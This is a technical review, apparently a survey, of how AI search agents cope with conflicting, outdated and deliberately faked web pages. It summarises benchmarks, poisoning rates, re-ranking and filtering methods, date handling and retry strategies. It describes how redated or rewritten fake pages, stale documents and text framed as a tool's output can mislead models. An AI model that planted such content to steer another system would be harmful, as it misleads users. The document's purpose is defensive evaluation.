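Outdated pages lowered scores by six to eight points. Replacing half of them with wrong-scope pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by another nine points but Qwen's by only two. The researchers favoured wrong-scope pages that were newer than the correct ones, so that a model couldn't succeed by always choosing the latest date. In the two earlier test sets they examined, nearly all the misleading pages were older than the correct ones, so that strategy would have worked.

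Fake pages did the most damage. Redated and rewritten pages always appeared together, so the experiment can't show which was worse. They made up about half of the misleading pages, far more than an ordinary search would return, judging by the five cases in 458 that Cattan and colleagues found, so those two rows are best read as a stress test. The amount of text doesn't seem to explain the losses. In a separate check on 64 questions, GPT-5.4-mini did about equally well with 5 or 20 outdated pages, regardless of where the correct page appeared.

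To find out what the models were relying on, the researchers swapped labels between pages and left the text unchanged. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when they swapped dates between outdated and correct pages, and by 23.6 points when they swapped domain names between fake and correct pages. Hu and colleagues interpret this as judging evidence by surface signals instead of content. That seems a little harsh, because the prompt told the models to use document dates to pick the latest valid value, and a careful person who couldn't look anything else up would also go by date and publisher. Relying on dates is still a practical problem, since anyone can put a new date on an old page.

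#### Attempts to reduce distraction

The researchers tried three ways of processing the pages before the model answered. Reranking multiplied each page's relevance score by

2^(−(d/365)²),

where d is the number of days between the page's date and the end of the year the question asks about, and kept the top ten pages. A page one year old keeps half its score and a page two years old keeps a sixteenth. Comparing meant extracting a candidate answer, evidence, date and source from every page, then having the model weigh these records against one another. In filtering, a separate call to the model removed pages that were off topic, superseded or untrustworthy.

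| Method (GPT-5.4-mini) | Outdated | Outdated and wrong-scope | With fakes | With fakes, domains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.6% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 34.0% |
| Rerank | 62.5% | 54.9% | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Compare records | 62.5% | 56.9% | 35.4% | 34.7% |
| Filter | 62.5% | 52.8% | 57.6% | 43.1% |

Only filtering made a real difference, and only against fake pages. On ordinary misleading pages, it was slightly worse than doing nothing. Reranking was bound to do poorly against fakes, because a redated page keeps almost its full score. Results for Qwen3.8-27B were similar. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the paper gives two different figures for filtering with fakes present, 19.8% in one table and 41.4% in another, so it's unclear whether filtering helped that model or hurt it badly.

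No method came close to the score achieved with only correct pages. The researchers left the larger models out of the controlled test because each could cost nearly $900 to run, so nobody knows how much better GPT-5.4 would have done.

### Errors the model was already inclined to make

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models adopt an error from an outside source much more readily when it matches a mistake they were already likely to make, so the same wrong evidence misleads some models more than others.

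The MIT researchers worked mainly with arithmetic, where they could measure a model's inclinations exactly. They had each model solve a problem 48 times without outside help and noted its most common wrong answer. Then they gave the model either that answer or another wrong one, presented as a calculator's output or a user's remark. The two wrong answers were matched for distance from the truth and for whether the last digit was right. Gemma 4 31B adopted its own usual mistake 65.4% of the time and the matched errors 6.4% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters adopted their own mistakes 99% of the time and the matched errors about 65%. All nine models in this experiment adopted their own mistakes more often than the matched errors.

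Kawada and Kellis describe it with an equation. Let t be the correct answer and v the wrong one the model is shown. If q is the probability the model gave each answer beforehand and p the probability afterwards, then

log [p(v)/p(t)] = w × log [q(v)/q(t)] + e,

where e is the push from the new evidence and w is the weight on the model's earlier opinion. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would have w = 1. The nine models had values between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their own opinion too little weight, but it still counted. Take w = 0.4 and two wrong answers, one of which the model initially considered 50 times as likely as the other. If the evidence pushes equally hard for each, the likelier one ends up with about five times the odds of adoption (50^0.4 ≈ 4.8).

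All nine models also adopted wrong answers more often from a tool than from a user. Users who wrote "my calculator showed" an answer were more persuasive than those who wrote "I believe the answer is", by a median of 17.6 points. No calculator was involved, so anyone who can write text that the model reads can make an answer more persuasive by attributing it to a tool.

Wrong evidence does the most harm to a model that would otherwise have been right. On problems that a model solved 76.3% of the time unaided, a near-miss answer cut its accuracy to 22.4%. On problems it almost never solved, a near miss raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because a number close to the truth narrows things down. (A wrong name wouldn't do that for a factual question.) Kawada and Kellis derive the reliability at which a source starts to help:

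break-even reliability = (G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋).

G is the model's accuracy unaided, P₋ its accuracy when the source is wrong, and P₊ its accuracy when the source is right. With G at 76.3% and P₋ at 22.4%, as above, and supposing P₊ is 95%, the source must be right about 74% of the time (53.9/72.6) for the model to match its unaided accuracy. A source that is right 70% of the time would make this model less accurate. This may explain GPT-5.4's poor scores with unfamiliar search tools, but Hu and colleagues didn't measure the quantities needed to check.

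Asking a model to check the evidence gives limited protection, because the model may still use evidence it has rejected. On logic puzzles, models that had correctly rejected a proposed solution when asked about it separately still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the puzzle. Similarly, the agents in the previous section judged search results useless but kept searching. Filtering may have worked against fakes because it removes rejected pages from the context before the model answers, so the model doesn't have to ignore them itself.

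This evidence comes from open-weight models and mostly involves single numbers, not web pages. Still, Yang and colleagues also saw models abandon correct answers for false search results. If the findings about numbers also hold for facts, an outdated page should be especially persuasive to a model whose training data contain the same outdated answer, and several attempts by one model could easily produce the same error.

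### A procedure for handling disagreement

No study has tested a complete procedure, but the results above support most of the parts.

To detect a disagreement, the model should open the pages rather than rely on snippets, which produced the false conflict over Toyota. For each page, it should record the answer, the date the answer applies to, the scope, and the publisher. Code can then compare the records and flag those that differ by more than formatting or precision. Extracting such records didn't improve accuracy in the TREK tests, so here they are meant to ensure that the agent detects the disagreement and can describe it to the user.

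The agent then classifies the disagreement by asking these questions in order:

1. Do the pages cover the same place, category, period and measure that the user asked about? If not, the scope differs.
2. Do the answers apply to different dates, and could the fact have changed in between? If so, one is an older version.
3. Does one page conflict with the original source, or with its own details? If so, it is unreliable.
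4. If none of these applies, the agent treats the disagreement as a real dispute.

Scope comes first because a newer page about a slightly different question looks just like an update.

When sources disagree, the agent runs one more search, either for the detail that separates the answers, such as "largest airport by passengers", or for the original record. It counts pages that copy from one another as one source. The code should delete rejected pages before the model writes its answer. A separate filtering call is worth making when the agent reads pages that anyone could have planted, but not when it searches a trusted collection. Since models often misjudge why sources disagree, an agent that is still unsure after the extra search should give both answers with their sources.

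How the agent words its answer depends on why the sources disagree. If the fact has changed, the agent should give the current answer and its date. If the sources differ in scope, it should label each answer ("by land area", "by passengers"). If the question is disputed, it should give each position and say who holds it. If it has rejected a page as unreliable, it can give only the right answer, unless the false one is so common that the user has probably seen it.

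For the High Plains question in the first worked example, the original agent found an elevation range of 1,800 to 7,000 feet, but Wikipedia now gives about 1,500 to 6,000. An agent that finds both shouldn't prefer the second just for being newer, because the land's elevation hasn't changed that much since 2022. The pages may use different boundaries for the region, or an editor may have corrected a mistake. The agent should look for a geological survey's figure and the boundary it uses. If it can't find one, it should answer that the land rises from roughly 1,500–1,800 feet in the east to 6,000–7,000 feet in the west, and cite both sources.

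## Answering when sources are out of date

An agent can find a single clear answer that was once right and no longer is. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a vulnerability in lodash, a JavaScript library, is still unpatched. The page that best matches the question is the original disclosure, which lists no fix. Two months after the disclosure, lodash's developers fixed the problem in version 4.17.12 and published a release note. An agent that reads only the disclosure will wrongly answer that the vulnerability is unpatched and cite a genuine, relevant page.

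The disclosure is now a stale document, meaning a genuine source that was once correct but no longer applies. Nothing in its text shows that it is stale.

### Three clocks

How a stale document affects an answer depends on three dates: when the model's training data ended, when someone wrote the page, and when the claim stopped being true. In the lodash case, the claim stopped being true when the patched version came out. A page's date isn't enough to tell when its claims expire, because a page from 2010 may still be right even if one from last month is already wrong.

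| | The page predates the change | The page is newer than the change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data ended before the change | Page and memory agree on the old answer | The page can correct the model |
| Training data ended after the change | The page can overturn a right answer | Page and memory agree on the current answer |

When a page and the model's memory contain the same outdated answer, the agent sees no conflict. A model may also have missed a change that happened before its training data ends. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, asked 12 models about medical recommendations that official bodies had reversed. The models got 88% to 100% right when the reversal was long established, but 61% to 90% when it was recent. The two sets contain different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

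Developers usually put today's date in the prompt, but this only partly updates the year reflected in the model's output. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used a system prompt to try to shift models to 351 target years. When asked for the current year, the models gave the target year 94.6% of the time. But when they continued phrases such as "In 2024 there", their choice between "was" and "will" matched the target year only 1.7% of the time. It isn't clear how much this matters for search, since the test used sentence fragments.

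### One outdated document against a right answer

Ahmed and colleagues mainly measured how often an outdated document overturns an answer that the model gets right without it, which they call stale-document poisoning. They collected 317 reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They asked each model every question without a document, kept the ones it answered correctly, and asked those again with the outdated document in the prompt:

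poisoning rate = answers that became wrong / answers that were right without the document.

Each document was a single line with a year and the old recommendation. When the models had no instruction about how to use the documents, the medical ones overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers (16 of 53) and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's (19 of 51). When the researchers told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they already knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

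The instruction made less difference outside medicine. With it, both models lost a smaller share of their right answers than they did in medicine. Without it, Llama also lost a smaller share, but Qwen lost a somewhat larger share in law and platform policy than in medicine. In the table below, the prompts with the instruction also described the document as "most current".

| Right answers lost | Qwen2.5-7B, no instruction | Qwen2.5-7B, told to follow | Llama-3.1-8B, no instruction | Llama-3.1-8B, told to follow |
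|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 43.6% | 61.8% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Software | 29.2% | 35.4% | 15.8% | 29.0% |
| Platform policy | 40.5% | 54.1% | 14.6% | 41.7% |

Larger models were no safer in medicine. With the instruction, Llama-3.1-70B lost 91% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-72B lost 85%. GPT-5.5, which answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own in every field, lost 74 of 83 medical answers, presumably also with the instruction. It lost 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though the software and policy samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

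A model told to follow the document does so partly because of the instruction. The rates without the instruction are therefore a better guide to ordinary search, where nobody has told the model to trust the page over its memory. The higher rates with the instruction are still relevant to developers, because many tell their agents to answer only from search results, which is much the same instruction.

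As a control, the researchers replaced each outdated medical document with a current one and kept the instruction. No right answer became wrong, and the current document corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that had been wrong. The losses are therefore unlikely to have come from random variation or extra text alone. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models can use documents well but can't tell which ones are still reliable. The control doesn't show how often a model would accept a current document in law or software, or without the instruction.

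In a separate prompt, the researchers gave the two small models each medical recommendation with its date and the date of the question, and asked whether it was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen separated the two groups fairly well, labelling 86 of the current ones current and 76 of the outdated ones uncertain. Yet it still answered 36 of 49 questions wrong when the prompt included an outdated recommendation it had labelled uncertain.

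### Moving only the date

An outdated document and a current one recommend different things, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of time. Ahmed and colleagues therefore took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old recommendation stopped applying. They kept the old document, the question and the two possible answers exactly the same and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. On the earlier date the old answer was right, and on the later date it was wrong. Their measure is

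applicability gap = share of old answers on the earlier date − share of old answers on the later date.

A model that always switches correctly scores 100 points, and one that ignores the date scores 0. In two further versions of the test, the researchers also stated when the old recommendation stopped applying, in a sentence or a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
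|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

When given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly on 6 of the 50 reversals and Llama-3.1-70B on 7. When an end date was stated, both made nearly every switch, but the small models improved much less.

The low scores in the first column partly reflect missing information. A person or a model would need to know when a 2015 guideline changed to tell whether it still applied in 2018 or 2023. Once the prompt supplies the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. For a search agent, finding out when a claim expired therefore matters more than knowing when the page was published.

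In the two large models, the researchers also copied the internal state at the question's date from one version of the prompt into the other. This moved the models' preference strongly towards the answer for the copied date. The same components compared ordinary numbers, so the models seem to use a general ability to compare to handle expiry dates.

### Re-ranking by date

Another approach is to keep outdated documents from reaching the model at all. Ahmed and colleagues built a search collection with one current and two outdated documents for each question, and re-ranked the top four results by

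score = 0.5 × relevance + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession.

Relevance measures how similar a document's meaning is to the question's. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Supersession is 1 if the document explicitly mentions replacing something and 0 otherwise.

Re-ranking with correct dates lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, and three of the four reductions were clearly larger than chance would explain. Without dates, poisoning fell by 1 to 4 points in three of the four cases and rose slightly in the other, all within the range of chance. When the researchers attached wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any field.

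Even with correct dates, the poisoning rate was 53% to 61%. The weight on recency may be too low. If the collection spans 20 years, a document that is two years newer gains only 0.5 × 2/20 = 0.05, which a small difference in wording can outweigh. In a simpler experiment, a rule favouring the newest document cut poisoning from 16 of 66 answers to none for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to none for Claude, but the researchers don't regard that as a realistic estimate. The re-ranker in the TREK tests, which cut a page's score sharply with age, didn't help against outdated pages.

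### When the agent can search again

The models in these tests received a single document, or one set of results, and couldn't search again. An agent can run another search and find what replaced the old claim, so the poisoning rates don't apply directly to agents. In the TREK tests, which always included the correct pages alongside the outdated ones, outdated pages lowered accuracy by only six to eight points.

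The benefit depends on whether the agent runs that second search. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, tested this with people who had died or left office between February and June 2026, after the models' training data ended. For each change, they asked a direct question, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare was alive. They also made an indirect request that didn't name the person, such as asking for veteran British computer scientists who could write the foreword to a new book. They kept a request only if the model, with search off, recommended the person in all three tries, so the model's answer without search was consistent but outdated in every test. An answer to the indirect request was correct if it didn't recommend that person.

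The table shows accuracy on the deaths when three models used their makers' own search tools.

| Model | Asked directly, low effort | Asked indirectly, low effort | Asked directly, high effort | Asked indirectly, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.0% | 58.5% | 96.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 57.5% | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 87.5% |

The agents could find the change almost every time, but often didn't look. Phukan and colleagues also gave eight models the same search tool and logged every query. For deaths, in 13 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort, at least three-quarters of the failures involved no search that could have revealed the death, even though the prompt gave the date and told the models to search before answering time-sensitive questions. Higher reasoning effort helped almost entirely by making the models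 check. They were more likely to check whether someone still held an office than whether someone had died, perhaps because people expect officeholders to change.

These results suggest that poisoning rates overstate the danger when a user asks directly about something that may have changed, as the lodash engineer did. The danger is greater when an old fact is an unstated assumption behind the answer. This evidence is indirect because the outdated belief in *BlindToChange* came from the model's memory. A stale page that seems to settle the question might make an agent even less likely to search again, but neither study measured this.

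### The dates that reach the agent

An agent has to work out what each date it receives refers to. A search result from Anthropic's tool can include a field called "page_age", which is April 30, 2025 for the Wikipedia article on Claude Shannon in the documentation's example. That date applies to the page, while the example search was looking for Shannon's date of birth, which does not go out of date.

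The page may also be an old copy. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up websites, changed the pages, and logged whether AI search services fetched the new versions. OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. On public pages with constantly rising numbers, such as a blockchain's length, OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven, while Google's were almost always current.

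These delays are harmless for most questions, but not for those about prices or election results. Only Anthropic's tool reported when it had fetched the page. The services also didn't pass on text in JSON-LD, machine-readable data that many sites embed in their pages and that may include publication dates. If a site gives a date only there, it will probably never reach the model.

The date a page was fetched can mislead a model. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two dated versions of the same Wikipedia page, such as one listing an ice hockey player's old team and one listing the new team. They asked about a day when the newer version applied. Each version also had a collection date, the day it was supposedly downloaded. In one condition the newer version had the collection date that matched the question, and in the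 other the researchers swapped the two collection dates.

That swap alone lowered the accuracy of five open-weight models by 38 to 51 points across 595 pages. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. In a smaller test, accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points when the models were told not to choose by collection date. The effect was much weaker when both collection dates were months away from the date in the question. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most about two points on Wikipedia pages, so the strongest current models seem largely to avoid this mistake. A developer who uses a smaller model should keep the fetch date in the log and out of the model's context.

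### When the search index changes

Even if no fact has changed, an update to the search index can change an agent's answers. To measure this, a tester has to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, did so with 400 questions and a frozen collection of web pages that they expanded from one portion to seven. The model, the prompt and the number of retrieved pages stayed the same. They collected two answers per question from each index and computed

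excess change = disagreement between the two indexes − disagreement between repeats on the same index.

A language model judged whether two answers meant the same thing, without knowing which index they came from. Answers from different indexes disagreed 21.125% of the time and repeated answers from the same index disagreed 10.875% of the time, a difference of 10.25 percentage points. A tester who compared only one answer from each index would therefore have attributed about twice as much change to the index as it caused.

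Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because most of the changes cancelled out or didn't affect the score. In 800 comparisons between an old answer and a new one, 46 went from matching the answer key to not matching it, and 34 went the other way. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to another. Some of those may have been correct, since the test required an exact match.

On 40 of the 400 questions, the model gave one answer both times with the small index and another both times with the large one. Asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it named the Devastator with the small index and the Executor, which is a different ship, with the large one. Other changes were improvements. With the small index the model couldn't identify who played Jill Bigelow in the series *Line of Duty*, and with the large one it correctly named Polly Walker.

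The size of the effect varied. On a second set of 200 questions, the excess change was 2.125 points, while accuracy rose by 1.25 points. The system searched only once before answering, so it couldn't follow up on a doubtful result as an agent can. Further searches might correct such a change or build on it. The expansion added pages to a frozen collection, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an index replaces old pages with newer ones.

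The method still works as a release test. A developer can ask a fixed set of questions at least twice before and twice after each index update, compute the excess change, and have a person read the answers that changed consistently. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of these changes, because in 35 of the 40 cases none of the four answers matched the answer key.

### Where "take the newest page" fails

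Preferring the newest page is a reasonable first guess for a changing fact, but the rule breaks down in several common situations.

Some questions ask about the past, so the newest source may not be the right one. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested nine models on 3,050 questions about 644 official customs documents from Bangladesh, where the right version is the one in force on the date in the question. The models were much better at finding the right version than at rejecting wrong ones. Oh and colleagues found that code can select the version. When the code gave the model only the latest version dated on or before the date in the question, accuracy on questions about the earlier date rose by 15 to 31 points. This method relies on already having identified which pages are versions of the same document, and it can discard a later correction.

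A newer document may also replace only part of an older one. *TimelyRAG* (2026) describes this pattern in heavily regulated fields, where an amendment changes selected clauses and leaves most of the text in force. If an amendment raises one fee in a schedule of twenty, an agent needs both documents, because the amendment omits the other nineteen fees and the original lists the old amount for the changed one.

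Documents about the same thing may belong to different sequences. For example, a library can have two vulnerabilities, and the newest release note may describe a fix for only one. Bacellar proves that if κ separate sequences share a name and can't otherwise be told apart, any method that sees only names and dates picks the right one at most 1/κ of the time in the worst case. With two sequences, that is half the time. The agent therefore has to read each document to find out what it replaces.

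Finally, a page with a new date may not contain new information. A site can republish an old article, and a recent article can repeat an old figure. A new page can also announce a rule that hasn't taken effect yet. Newer pages that answer a slightly different question add to the problem, as the TREK tests showed.

### A procedure for dates

The following steps draw on separate experiments, and their combined effect is unknown.

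The agent first determines what date the question is about, assuming today unless the user indicates otherwise. It then lists the facts that the answer depends on, including unstated ones, such as that a museum is open. Checking all of them would take too many searches. Phukan and colleagues suggest choosing which to check by how likely each fact is to have changed and how much the answer depends on it. For example, a person is unlikely to have died in any given month, but a death would rule out recommending them as a speaker.

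For each page, the agent records the date it was published or last updated, when the claim began to apply, and when it stopped, if the page gives an end date. *post-graph-rag* (2026), a system that stores facts with their dates, discards vague expressions such as "later" because a wrong date is worse than none. The re-ranking results support discarding them.

To find what replaced a claim, the agent should search for the subject's name together with the kind of event that would make the claim outdated, such as "lodash fixed in version", "recall" or "overruled". The user's own wording is a poor query for this. In Bacellar's collection of 2,300 documents, the lodash release note ranked 420th for the engineer's question, because the note uses words like "release" and "fixed" while the question uses words like "vulnerability" and "unpatched".

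Bacellar tested a two-stage method that first finds the page matching the question and then looks up later documents on the same subject. A search succeeded if its top five results supported the right answer and included any document that replaced one of them. The share of successful searches rose from 27% to 97.5% for security advisories, from 17% to 93% for overruled Supreme Court decisions, and from 6% to 77% for drug records. GPT-4o-mini wrongly claimed in 39% of cases that no patch existed when it used ordinary search, and in 16% when it used the two-stage method. The tests used fixed document collections and software that could look up documents by subject, so an agent on the open web will probably do worse.

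Adding the current year to every query can bias the results. *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that Anthropic found this happening when Claude needlessly added "2025" to its searches, and fixed it by improving the search tool's description.

**An agent usually has to infer when a claim ended**, because few pages give an end date. *NuggetIndex* (2026) does this with a rule that ordinary code can apply. A claim starts on its stated start date or, if it has none, on the document's date. It stays open until its stated end date, until a later revision of the same page drops it, or until a different value for the same fact appears with a later start date and at least two pieces of evidence. Requiring two pieces of evidence stops a single mistaken page from closing a correct claim, but it may delay a genuine update that only one official source has published. An exception for official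 sources would be sensible.

The code should tell the model in the prompt, in plain words, when a claim expired, such as "this claim stopped applying when version 4.17.12 came out". In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, large models used such statements almost perfectly, while small ones often ignored them. For a small model, the code should remove the expired page unless the user wants the history.

The answer should include the date its evidence applies to and the date of the search, which can be years apart. For lodash, the agent would answer that version 4.17.12 fixed the vulnerability and cite the release note with its date. If it finds no replacement for an old claim, it should say something like "the latest guideline I found is from 2021, and a search today turned up no newer one". This lets the user judge whether 2021 is recent enough, without presenting a failed search as proof that nothing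 has changed. If the search service reports when it fetched the page, the agent should state that time with any fact that changes within a day.

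## Starting again: when another attempt helps

An agent can search well, weigh sources and check dates, and still end with a low-confidence answer or none at all. The code that runs the agent can then start the question again. Developers do this in four main ways, which differ in what the new attempt starts with.

| The new attempt starts with | What this gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
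| The question alone | The earlier misreadings are gone | The agent repeats old searches and perhaps the old mistake |
| A summary of the last attempt | Useful pages and facts survive | The summary may pass on a wrong conclusion |
| A list of earlier answers to avoid | The agent looks for new candidates | One of the answers on the list may be right |
| Feedback from an outside check | The agent learns that it failed, and perhaps why | Few real questions come with such a check |

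### What a failure signal changes

Suppose an agent answers 70% of questions correctly, and a second attempt would fix 30% of its wrong answers but spoil 15% of its right ones. Retrying every question gains 9 points and loses 10.5, so accuracy falls by 1.5 points. If a reliable check identifies the wrong answers, the code can retry only those and gain the 9 points without spoiling any right answers.

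Early studies of self-correction disagreed because some told the model when its answer was wrong and others didn't. In Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, an agent that fails a task writes a short note about what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with that note. On factual questions, the agent learned that it had failed because the code compared its answer with the answer key. Later that year, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review their answers without telling them which were wrong. Accuracy didn't improve, because the models changed at least as many right answers to wrong ones as they fixed.

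Outside information can partly replace the answer key. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested Reflexion on about 100 HotpotQA questions. Averaged over several models, the score was 80.8% with no correction, 69.5% with Reflexion but no outside tools, and 88.0% with Reflexion and tools. The researchers think weaker models got stuck on wrong answers when they had no tools. But another method, Self-Refine, gained 4.7 points without tools, so correction from memory isn't always harmful. Reasoning models gained little overall, probably because they already check their work as they go.

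Retrying after a failure signal also helps when the agent writes no note about what went wrong. In *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B up to three tries at tasks in four simulated environments, stopping at the first success. In the household game ALFWorld, plain ReAct's success rate rose from 17.1% after one try to 27.2% after three. Reflexion, which writes notes between tries, reached 29.7%. After three tries, Reflexion was 2 to 5 points ahead of ReAct in three environments and about 2 points behind in the fourth.

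### Feedback that names the defect

How much a note helps depends on what the feedback contains. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs that solve optimisation problems by a prescribed method. Algorithm design is very different from answering factual questions, but the automatic checks make the effect of feedback easy to measure. After a failure, the agent either started again from the original task or received its old program with a diagnosis that the same model had written after reading the check results.

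The models failed 119 first attempts. One retry with a diagnosis fixed 94 of them, and one plain restart fixed 67. Across up to ten attempts, 66% of retries with a diagnosis succeeded, compared with 39% of plain restarts. The counts after one retry are the fairer comparison because both methods faced the same 119 failures. The percentages also include later retries, and the plain restarts had more of those.

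When a judge model rejected the code and named a specific defect, the next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the checks reported only that the solution wasn't good enough, the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases (39%), the same rate as for plain restarts, though these may have been harder tasks.

The size of the advantage of retrying with a diagnosis over plain restarting depends heavily on one model. The judge most often rejected programs for claiming without proof that a solution was optimal, and Claude Sonnet 5 made 92 of the 96 such claims. If the judge had let that mistake pass, the lead after one retry would have shrunk from 27 tasks to 8. The retries with a diagnosis also started from the old program, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the diagnosis. By the tenth attempt, plain restarting had nearly caught up, fixing 110 of the 119 failures compared with 117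 for retries with a diagnosis.

Telling a search agent "the cited page doesn't contain this number" identifies a specific defect, unlike asking "Are you sure?", and ordinary code can sometimes detect that defect.

### Why later attempts succeed less often

Let qⱼ be the probability that attempt j fails, given that every earlier attempt failed. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then

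1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_N.

In practice, q rises from one attempt to the next. If it stayed the same, a few retries would solve almost everything. One reason it rises is that the easy questions drop out early, leaving the hard ones. The other is that text from a failed attempt can mislead the next one. Discarding the agent's history can help only with the second problem. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) uses this formula to explain why doing so sometimes helps, by removing misleading text, and sometimes hurts, by removing evidence.

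Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models the effect of misleading text. If p₀ is the chance of success with a clean context, and p₁ is the lower chance when a failed attempt is still there, then

chance of success within K attempts = p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹].

A coding agent that retried in the same context solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first try and 81.2% within three. If the tries had been independent, it would have solved 98.6%. The formula gives 81.2% if p₁, the chance that each retry succeeds, is 11.3%, but with one free parameter and one figure to match, it could have fitted almost any result. Two other coding agents started afresh each time and fell even further below the rate expected from independent tries. One of them solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first try and 49.5% within five, compared with an expected 86.7%. Yang attributes this to differences in difficulty between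 tasks, which could equally explain the result for the agent that kept its context. The advice to always clear the context before a retry therefore rests on the model's assumptions, and these data don't test it.

### When the earlier answer stays in the conversation

A proper test compares the same question with and without the earlier error. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) ran such a test in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, using BrowseComp-Plus, the set of hard questions and documents that Liu and Zhu also used. They first had four models answer from memory. When a model was wrong, they put its answer into a new conversation as a hint, phrased as a hedged guess, a flat statement ("The answer is…"), or a claim from a user who was certain and wanted confirmation.

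The largest experiment covered 709 questions and 26,665 test conditions. The models couldn't search, and the researchers supplied the text. The table shows how often the models repeated their wrong answer after the flat statement.

| Text supplied | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 | gpt-oss-120b | Nemotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 94.8% | 71.6% | 96.6% |
| On topic, without the answer | 37.9% | 50.0% | 63.0% | 88.9% |
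| From relevant documents, without the answer | 26.2% | 29.3% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Includes the answer | 2.1% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 27.5% |

Three of the four models almost always dropped the wrong answer once they were shown the right one. When the evidence fell short, the error persisted and could also lead a model to answer wrongly where it would otherwise have abstained. With on-topic text and no hint, Gemma abstained on 383 questions. After a flat statement of the wrong answer, it gave that answer to 160 of them.

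Nemotron was much easier to mislead. With the answer in the text, it scored 73.2% without a hint, 57.2% after the flat statement and 40.3% when the user insisted. An insisting user also lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 94.9% to 82.4%, but it declined to answer more often than it agreed. Declining to confirm a false claim is reasonable, so that drop is partly due to how answers were scored.

#### With a search tool

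Pagadala and colleagues then let two of the models run their own searches on 100 questions, with up to 20 rounds of tool use. This time the hint was a hedged guess, and in some attempts it was correct.

| Model and hint | Correct | Repeated the wrong answer | Opened a page with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, no hint | 29% | 2% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5, wrong hint | 26% | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5, correct hint | 46% | 2% | 38% |
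| Nemotron, no hint | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Nemotron, wrong hint | 19% | 21% | 14% |
| Nemotron, correct hint | 34% | 1% | 12% |

A wrong hint made the wrong answer more common but had no clear effect on accuracy. Nemotron's accuracy rose from 13% to 19%, but this is probably noise, since a plain rerun of Qwen3.5 changed its score by 4 points. Correct hints helped a lot, but more than half of the attempts that began with the right answer still didn't return it. If a developer carries low-confidence answers into the next attempt, the agent will probably lose some of the right ones.

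The two agents went wrong at different stages. Of the ten Qwen3.5 attempts that ended on the earlier wrong answer, eight had the answer page in their search results, but only three opened it. None of Nemotron's 21 such attempts had the page in their results. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the agents' chance of finding the right pages by an average of 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only half a point.

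#### Fixing one stage at a time

The researchers next changed one stage at a time, on 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. In one set of attempts, they put the answer page at the top of the first search results, but the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of attempts. Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and by 10 for Nemotron, which could be chance with so few questions.

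In another set they placed the decisive passage directly in the context. Accuracy was then 57 points higher than with unaided search for Qwen3.5 and 26 points higher for Nemotron. Nemotron should have done much better, since it answered 89% of the same questions correctly from the same passages when search was switched off. With search available, it kept searching up to the 20-round limit in 19 of 51 attempts and then returned no answer, even when asked for one without tools. A developer who saw only the final failures might have tried to improve the search engine, even though the model already had the passage it needed.

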